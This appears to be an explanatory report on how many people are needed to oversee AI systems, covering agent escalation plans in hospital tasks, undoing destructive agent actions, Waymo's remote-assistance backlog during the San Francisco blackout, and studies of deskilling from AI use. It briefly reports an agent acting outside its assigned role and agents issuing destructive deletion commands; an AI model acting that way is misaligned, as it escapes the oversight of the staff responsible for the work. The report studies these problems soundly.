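*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) examines what agents do as problems pile up. The study tested two leading models of June 2026 on twelve hospital and clinic tasks, such as registering patients or monitoring them overnight, and ran each task five times per model. Each of the 120 runs went through light, medium and heavy difficulty. Each stage added a technical fault, a problem with the patient and an operational problem such as a staff shortage or a queue, while earlier problems stayed unresolved.

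| Agents' action plans (of 120) | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involve some human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Depend on a person to complete the core task | 0 | 54 | 88 |

Asking for help is often the right response, and much better than going ahead with a destructive command. The study design also encouraged it, because each stage left the agents fewer ways to solve the problem alone. But although all 120 plans at the heavy stage involved people, only 62 directed a specific request to an identifiable role or team. A nurse who sees a general call for assistance has to find out what help the agent needs, what it has already tried and whether someone else has responded.

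Some agents also took on work outside their role. One meant only to register patients told someone with a bleeding hand to keep firm pressure on the bandage. That is sound first aid, but staff would need to know that the agent had given the advice.

The models wrote plans but did not carry them out, so the study cannot show how well the handovers would have gone. It does suggest that supervising an agent can seem easy on ordinary days and become demanding when the ward is already short-staffed.

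### Why undoing matters more than fast reading

If an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and its supervisor needs 15 seconds to read each one, reading them all takes 50 minutes. Reading twice as fast would cut that to 25 minutes, but the supervisor still couldn't tell from the text of a command that a token had more power than its owner realised, or that a state file described the wrong system. The supervisor also has to catch every harmful action before it takes effect.

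People can still correct an agent's mistake if the action is reversible. Crane reacted in ten minutes, so with the 48-hour delay in place he would have had time to cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab describes Railway's aim as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Developers seem to want this too. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were about firm limits, visible behaviour or actions that people can undo.

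Software can also judge an action by its effects if the action can be undone. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. An automated approver then checks the changes, and Caper either keeps them or rolls them back. On one set of test tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. On a second set, which the researchers built themselves, the harm was hidden inside a program that the command called, and the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%.

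The ability to undo an agent's actions is of little use unless someone has time to notice the problem and respond. Grigorev got his database back because Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see, and the recovery still took 24 hours, a long phone call and a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. If he had been supervising five other agents that night, he might have discovered the loss much later. He now restores a backup automatically every night to check that it works, and he reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

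Some harm also remains after a successful recovery. Railway restored the bookings, but their loss had already disrupted the rental firms' Saturday. A payment, an email to a customer or a dose of medicine may be impossible to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would take about four irreversible ones, few enough for a person to check each one carefully.

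Someone would first have to identify those four. Anthropic based its estimate on how its own model assessed single actions, without the rest of the session. Whether an action is reversible also depends on the system that receives it. Before Railway changed its software, an operator could not have told from the words "delete this volume" whether the deletion could be undone for two days or not at all.

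## How many people are needed when many failures arrive at once?

A company that runs many AI systems has to decide in advance how many people to keep on duty so that someone is free to undo a system's mistake. Robotaxis are the best-documented case. Waymo has published some figures about its staff, and state regulators asked it to explain an evening in December 2025 when its cars needed more help than those staff could give.

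### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice that office staff give to a driverless vehicle on the road. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a system in which the car requests advice when its software is uncertain what to do, such as whether it is safe to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out. An agent answers, and the software uses or rejects the advice. The agents do not steer, and they do not watch any car between requests. A specialised group in the US, the Event Response Team, handles harder jobs such as coordinating with emergency services and dealing with the aftermath of a collision.

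In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, including that team, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, but an agent's workload also depends on how often the vehicles request help. An agent would receive fewer than two requests an hour if each vehicle sent one a day, but one about every 14 seconds if each vehicle sent one every ten minutes.

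In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of autonomous vehicles (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. The report treats the refusals mainly as a question of honesty, because cars that often need help are less autonomous than their makers suggest. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can work out how close their remote staff are to saturation.

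Much of the report covers who the agents are and how fast their connections are. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. These staff make up half of its remote assistance workforce and need a local driving licence, not an American one. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 for an agent in the US. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This is a concern for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, but less so for agents who respond to requests from a car that has already stopped. All seven companies also said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts this because of the school bus incident in Austin.

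A tenth of a second matters very little when a car has to wait several minutes for an agent to become free, as some did in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and for several hours they had few problems. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the company detected the first dark signals around noon. At about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back to the depot because some of its own facilities had lost power.

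At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and agents took longer than usual to answer. Some cars waited for answers at the dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in.

The cars sent these requests as a precaution. Three days after the blackout, Waymo explained in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked well in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

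City staff had trouble reaching Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that dispatchers had called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times. One of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached the company's executives almost immediately.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed answers on the hotline, which suggests that the two services shared staff.

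SFCTA also reports the number of stoppages, over 1,500, as the number of robotaxis that stalled. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m. among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area at any point during those hours, an average of almost two per car.

Even 1,593 is probably too high as a measure of the backlog. California defines a stoppage as a halt of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says the total may include waits in ordinary traffic, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed help. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to collect the rest, which matches the 63 manual retrievals SFCTA reports.

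Waymo knows of two of these cars that the city's own staff moved, but The Voice of San Francisco, summarising Carroll's testimony, says there were many. It quotes her complaint that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company.

Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety expert, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, in remarks that Fortune published. He thought the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

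Waymo's representatives told the March hearing that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. They also said they had kept the service running at first so that passengers could reach their destinations safely.

Waymo's own timeline largely supports Koopman. When requests surged, traffic lights had been dark for five hours and some of the company's buildings had lost power, and Waymo still took almost another hour to suspend the service. But the cars had been getting through during those five hours, which gave managers some reason for confidence. A team can seem to be keeping up until shortly before it falls behind, as in the German hospitals. Suspending the service also doesn't clear the streets at once, because each car still has to reach a parking space or a depot and may need help at several dark junctions on the way.

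The delays may have had causes besides a shortage of agents. Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith considered several in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, including a loss of wireless service and cars that rejected every piece of advice. Another was a weakness he had seen across the industry, poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many. This weakness can make delays much longer than a lack of staff alone would. Images from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who takes requests in the order they arrive may spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front of it does.

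### How a backlog grows

An example with invented rates shows how quickly agents can fall behind. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each sends one request an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each request. That makes 25 hours of work per hour, so on average 25 of the 70 agents are busy. The other 45 are free, and a car gets an answer almost immediately.

Each agent can answer 120 requests an hour, so 70 agents can answer 8,400. If requests quadruple to 12,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and the next car has to wait about 13 minutes while the agents answer them.

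| Requests per hour | Agents needed to keep up | Requests waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 25 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 6,000 | 50 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 9,000 | 75 | 300 | About 2 minutes |
| 12,000 | 100 | 1,800 | About 13 minutes |

Requests can more than double without a noticeable delay. Above 2.8 times the normal rate, the wait grows for as long as the surge lasts, even though the agents work at their usual speed.

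Slower answers have the same effect as extra requests. If requests only double, but a chaotic junction takes a minute to assess, the company again needs 100 agents, and the wait after half an hour is again about 13 minutes. Some problems take much longer. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) describes Zoox robotaxis that got stuck in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity. Resolving the problem took about ten minutes, even with remote help. An agent who spent those ten minutes on a single car could have given 20 short answers instead.

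The example exaggerates the backlog in one way, because a car waiting for an answer does not send new requests. If only moving cars send requests, at four an hour each, the queue levels off at about 900 cars. The other 2,100 then send 8,400 requests an hour, which is as many as the agents can answer. Each stopped car waits between six and seven minutes, and nearly a third of the fleet is stopped at any time. However, stopped cars may block others and cause new requests.

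In another way, the example is too optimistic. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 agents could have confirmed all of that Saturday's 7,000 dark-signal crossings in 50 minutes. Since Waymo's agents fell behind, probably their answers took much longer, fewer than 70 agents were available, or many requests were about something other than the signals. Poor handling of the queue, which Smith suspected, could also explain the delay. Waymo has not published the figures needed to tell which explanation is right.

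A backlog can also outlast the surge that caused it. The agents can clear 1,800 waiting requests in 20 minutes if new requests fall back to 3,000 an hour, but they need four and a half hours if new requests fall only to 8,000 an hour. Acting early therefore helps a great deal, since only 600 requests are waiting ten minutes into the surge.

### Failures with a common cause

On an ordinary day, the cars' requests for help are mostly unrelated. One car stops behind a delivery van while another, across town, meets a road crew. The requests arrive at scattered times, so in the example, chance alone would rarely keep more than 40 agents busy at once. A manager who had seen only ordinary days might conclude that the company doesn't need the other 30.

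This temptation grows with the fleet, because random ups and downs tend to even out across more cars. At the same invented rates, a fleet of 300 cars would need about eight agents, or one for every 38 cars, to be equally safe from chance surges. A fleet of 3,000 would need about 40, or one for every 75.

The calculation assumes that the cars run into trouble independently, but in a common-cause failure, one event affects many systems at once. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same problem, and because they ran the same software, they responded in the same cautious way. Human drivers vary more at a dark junction, where some will go while others hesitate.

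Systems running identical software may also make the same mistake. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents, including one in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

The same event can also disable the help a company keeps in reserve. The blackout hit Waymo's own facilities as well as the traffic lights, and the gridlock probably slowed the crews collecting the cars. Smith notes that if the outage had cut off all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help, however many agents were on duty.

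Other AI systems carry the same risk. If a faulty update stopped the sepsis software from sending alerts on one ward, nurses from the next ward could help with the extra checks. But if it stopped alerts throughout the hospital, every ward would have extra checks to do, and none could spare nurses to help another.

Employing enough people for such events is expensive. In the example, a company would need 100 agents to keep up with quadrupled demand, and 75 of them would have no questions to answer on a normal day. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, wants Waymo to expand its staff and be able to bring in many more people during emergencies. Kuntz and colleagues' cost estimates favour that approach in hospitals, but Waymo's backlog formed in less than an hour, so extra agents would have had to start work within minutes.

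Companies can also reduce the number of requests. Waymo has done this both by changing its software so that its cars send fewer and by taking cars off the road.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals spike. The company could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so they send fewer questions. Axios quotes an industry executive who describes a further step, in which a car at certain times and places proceeds even if remote assistance has not replied.

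That removes a human check in unusual conditions. The loss may be small, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals and an agent's answer can be wrong, as it was in Austin. The best test of the check's value would be how often agents told a car not to cross, but Waymo has not released that figure.

Waymo told the March hearing that it had also given hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for prioritizing problems. It declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to cars was, or when it would have more capacity.

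These changes helped little on 4 July 2026. Large crowds and unplanned road closures caused gridlock after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (ALT 98.7 FM, 2026). More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them away (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

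Extra remote agents could have done little about this, because they could not recharge a battery or reopen a road by giving advice. Tow crews and chargers mattered more that night. A company that plans only for a shortage of agents may run out of other resources, such as these. The fireworks were also much easier to plan for than a substation fire, because everyone knew the date.

Waymo has paused service for several storms. Five days after the blackout, it paused in San Francisco because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In May 2026 it paused in Texas because of forecast storms, as the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports.

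Forecasts don't always give enough notice. That same week in Atlanta, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour. Waymo said roads began flooding before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, according to Quartz (2026).

Waymo had been tracking a storm for hours and had already reduced its operations when it suspended its whole Bay Area service on 18 November 2026, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Waymo notified riders through the app shortly after 11 a.m.

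Some cars were already having problems by then. At about 10:20 a.m., one stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the only passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Around the same time, a passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach customer support. He guessed that too many people were calling.

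The disruption was probably smaller than during the blackout because the fleet was smaller, but a proper comparison would need a count of that morning's stoppages. Five days later, Waymo paused its entire Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on a Monday, before the next storm arrived. City officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

Taking a fleet off the road reliably prevents a backlog, because the vehicles then need hardly any remote assistance, but it also leaves passengers without a ride. That is tolerable while most of them have other ways to travel. It would be a serious problem in a city where many people had given up their cars and needed to evacuate. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for this dependence on the fleet and for the possibility that remote assistants and retrieval crews will be overwhelmed.

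Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings think companies should have to meet more permit requirements as their fleets grow, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A regulator could require a company to show how many simultaneous requests it can handle and how quickly it can clear its cars from the streets. The regulator would learn more from either figure than from the ratio of agents to cars.

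### The Montefiore layoffs

Robotaxi companies had to build their remote staff from nothing. A hospital that adopts AI already has people who know how to do the work, and they can serve as a reserve even if nobody planned it. The hospital can keep some of them available for bad days or save money by employing fewer. It can also lose its reserve without layoffs, for example if AI-made schedules match the number of nurses closely to expected demand.

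In July 2026, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 utilization review nurses, some of whom had worked there for decades. They examined patients' records to show insurers that care was medically necessary and eligible for coverage. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, says AI software from Datavant replaced them (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026).

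Earlier in the year, the city's nurses had gone on strike for 41 days and won a contract that included safeguards against AI. Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee, says the layoffs violate that contract. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, said the nurses returned from the strike to find that their workflows had changed without explanation. The union contacted management, and about three months later every nurse in the department received 45 days' notice.

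Montefiore describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Joe Solmonese, a senior vice-president, called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and said the hospital invests in technology to get the best care and outcomes for patients. In his statement as TechSpot quotes it, he does not say which claims are wrong.

The two sides describe the job differently. If it was mostly paperwork and the software does it well, patients may lose nothing, and the hospital could spend the savings on their care. Shuler says the job often involved complex discussions about matters such as medication changes and discharge planning, which AI would struggle to handle. Settling this would require comparing refused claims, delayed discharges and errors before and after the change, but neither side offers those figures.

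The layoffs did not directly reduce the number of bedside nurses, but they removed the people best able to review cases by hand if the software failed. A software failure could affect many cases at once, whereas 12 nurses are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day. Montefiore may have other staff or an outside firm that can do the reviews. If it does not, part of its savings came from giving up its backup for when the software fails.

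A dispute over 12 jobs cannot show how often this happens. TechSpot says more companies are rehiring workers they had replaced with AI after the automation did not work as well as expected, which suggests some employers cut too many jobs. But rehiring can take weeks or months, which is too long to help on the day a system fails.

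## Does working with AI erode the skill needed to take over from it?

Even if an employer keeps enough people on duty to take over from an AI system, they may no longer do the work well. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators. In a survey of US health workers reported by Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. It is hard to tell whether they are right, partly because people use "deskilling" to mean several different problems.

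### Losing a skill, never learning it, and not trying

Deskilling in the strict sense is the loss of a skill that a person once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how this happens gradually. Each decision to leave a task to the machine may be reasonable, but together they take away the practice that maintained the skill. A nurse who screened patients for sepsis by hand for ten years and then relied on alerts for five may have become slow and unsure at screening by hand.

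A nurse who trained after alerts came into use may never have learned to screen patients without them. A hospital can easily overlook this because it has no earlier, better performance by that nurse to compare with, and it may find out only when the software fails.

A nurse can also keep the skill but not use it fully. Someone used to software catching what they miss may look less carefully on a day when it is off.

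Reduced effort, faded skills and skills that were never taught all lead to worse work without the AI, so a single test cannot distinguish them. They probably develop at different speeds. Effort can drop within days and recover just as quickly, while a skill built up over decades should take longer to fade. A few days' practice will not produce a skill that was never taught.

### What to compare with what

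Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the question a precise form. They define a "skilling effect", which compares two results for the same person at the same moment, both without AI. In one case the person has had AI for every earlier decision and has just lost it. In the other the person has never had it. Averaged over everyone in the study, the effect at time *t* is:

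skilling effect = average of [result at *t* without AI, after having it until then − result at *t* without ever having had it]

If the result measured is the share of correct decisions, a negative number means that exposure to AI made people worse at working alone, and a positive number means that they learned from it.

Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without AI over the same period, so they need a comparison group that never had the AI. Many studies instead compare people with their own past, which can mislead in either direction. Suppose a trainee finds growths in 20% of patients before using AI and in 26% a year later, working alone. If a year of ordinary practice would have brought the trainee to 30%, the skilling effect is minus four percentage points, even though the trainee improved. If this year's patients have fewer growths than last year's, a doctor's detection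 rate will fall even if the doctor is as good as ever.

The definition covers all three problems, so a measurement based on it can show how much worse people have become but not why. Researchers have rarely tried to measure anything like this in trials. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use of the algorithm.

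### The Polish colonoscopy study

Most of the field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark anything in the live video that looks like a growth.

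Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the equipment automatically turned the AI on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

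Before the AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points. The margin of error comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

standard error = √(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.0229, or 2.29 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, on either side of the estimate. Calculated from unrounded figures, it runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

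So chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the interval does not account for anything else that changed between autumn and winter, and it treats the examinations as independent even though the same 19 doctors did them all. Budzyń and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that allowed for differences between doctors and adjusted for patients' age and sex. In that analysis, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

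A commentary that Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes called this "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Others have found several reasons for doubt.

The patients differed between the two periods. Those in the later group were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas more than twice as often in patients over 60. The later group also included more men, which should have raised the rate because men tend to have more adenomas. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the later period, up from 795. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, argues in *Artificial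 Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that some of these differences probably remained after adjustment, and finds it unclear whether the centres had assigned all of the later unaided patients at random.

In the later period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%), lower than their rate without it in the autumn. Either the winter's patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation based on the doctors, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors who worked without it for comparison had already come to rely on it.

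The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back. Doctors who hurry find less, so these times could have shown whether the doctors were less careful on days without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays another criticism, that the study's secondary measures did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but these are so rare that the study could have missed a change of almost half.

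The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates also fell furthest at centres where they had started high. People who do unusually well in one period often do less well in the next, even if nothing about them has changed.

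Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas. They had decades of practice, the later period lasted only about three months, and they still did 47% of the examinations in that period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to dismiss the possibility that performance was drifting for other reasons, but it counts equally against deskilling in the strict sense. They propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which would be a loss of effort rather than skill.

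### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 through 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection over time. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI arrived improved even in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% neither improved nor declined when they worked without AI.

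An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also noted that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI on its team. The editorial wrongly attributed the Polish fall especially to less experienced doctors, when all 19 were veterans. The Japanese doctors had three more years of practice by the end, so they should perhaps have improved anyway. Without a group that never used it, nobody can tell whether AI helped them, made no difference or held them back.

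In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), Henry and East objected that the doctors found more of the dangerous growths when working without AI. The reported rate of invasive cancer was 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggest that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths.

The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small. Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the high-grade adenomas come to 3.4% and 3.1%, although the reply gives 4.6% and 3.0%. The published percentages are probably shares of all the adenomas found, which would lower the figure for AI because those examinations found more small adenomas. If so, there is little difference in high-grade adenomas. Chance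 would produce a gap as large as the one in cancers only about once in 25 times. The team points out that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups probably differed in ways the matching had missed.

This dispute is about what doctors miss while the AI is on. If anything, the fact that they found more cancers without it suggests their own skills were intact. The reply concedes, however, that the same doctors worked both with and without the AI throughout, which makes it hard to separate the tool's direct effect from anything they learned from it.

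The newest trial measured doctors' performance after removing the AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Some of the growths counted this way are not adenomas.

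The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Nearly all of this group's rise between the first and last phases disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, because those who did most of the final examinations had found more polyps from the start. Between the first and last phases, three doctors in each group got worse, while three experienced and two less experienced doctors got better.

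The trial has weaknesses too. The less experienced doctors had on average about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, so their flat result could mean that they missed an improvement that might have been expected. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

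The studies differ in how much unaided practice the doctors had and when the researchers tested them.

| Study | Unaided work while the AI was in use | When researchers measured unaided work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 47% of examinations, over three months | On days without AI, while doctors used it on other days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | About half, over three years | In rooms without AI, while doctors used it in other rooms | No decline |
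| Pedersen and colleagues | None of the examinations studied in the AI phase | After the clinics had removed the AI | No significant change |

The Norwegian doctors had the least unaided practice in the AI phase, so they should have declined most if lack of practice were the main danger. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall was a temporary effect that lasts only while doctors keep switching between working with and without AI. That fits a loss of effort better than a loss of skill. But the Japanese doctors switched for three years without a decline, so switching alone is not enough to cause one. The Norwegian result is also an average over the whole final phase, so it could mask an early decline if doctors were rusty for the first ten examinations and recovered during the next hundred.

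The Norwegian trial deserves the most weight on whether the loss of skill lasts, because it was planned in advance, followed the same doctors throughout and tested them after the AI was removed. For experienced doctors, it found an odds ratio of 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This makes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. At the bottom of the interval, a detection rate of 28% would drop to about 23%.

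*Augmentation or erosion?* classes the evidence for lost skill as a "signal", meaning it rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations. However, its search missed the Norwegian trial. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, which takes that trial into account, calls the studies inconsistent. A temporary drop in care while AI is in use remains possible, but there is no good evidence that experienced colonoscopists forget how to do their job. None of the studies tested doctors who had used AI for years with no unaided practice, the situation Bainbridge worried about most.

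### People who learn with AI

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning something in the first place, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library they did not know. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, which they took without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, according to Lenharo.

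The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average. Its users did particularly badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code, which a programmer has to do when an AI's code fails. These engineers had finished a task without learning what someone who did it by hand would have learned, but they had not lost an existing skill.

How the engineers used the assistant also seems to matter. Those who handed it the coding scored lowest, while some who kept working on the problem themselves learned about as much as usual. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that only access to the AI was randomly assigned, so the engineers who delegated everything may have been less interested in the library to begin with.

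Other experiments are more encouraging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI after some of them had studied with an assistant. Those who had studied with the assistant scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage once they had to work without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a trial with high-school students in which Bastani and colleagues found that unrestricted AI help in mathematics lowered students' later scores without AI, and that a version designed for tutoring largely avoided the harm.

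A manager may not notice when learning suffers. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some of them could ask an AI for part of the answer. Predictions of how people would do alone, based on their results in the middle period, were too high for those who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. An employer who judges junior staff by the work they produce with AI could similarly misjudge who could take over from it. People improved more if they spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help, and the number of requests mattered little after accounting for this.

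### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform in the minutes after losing an AI they have been using. In their first experiment, adults worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available in a sidebar and some without. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

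Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions. But people with an AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only six of 191 from the other, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

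Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the group without AI solved 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 points to six. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference was no longer statistically significant. The lower scores were concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Again, participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

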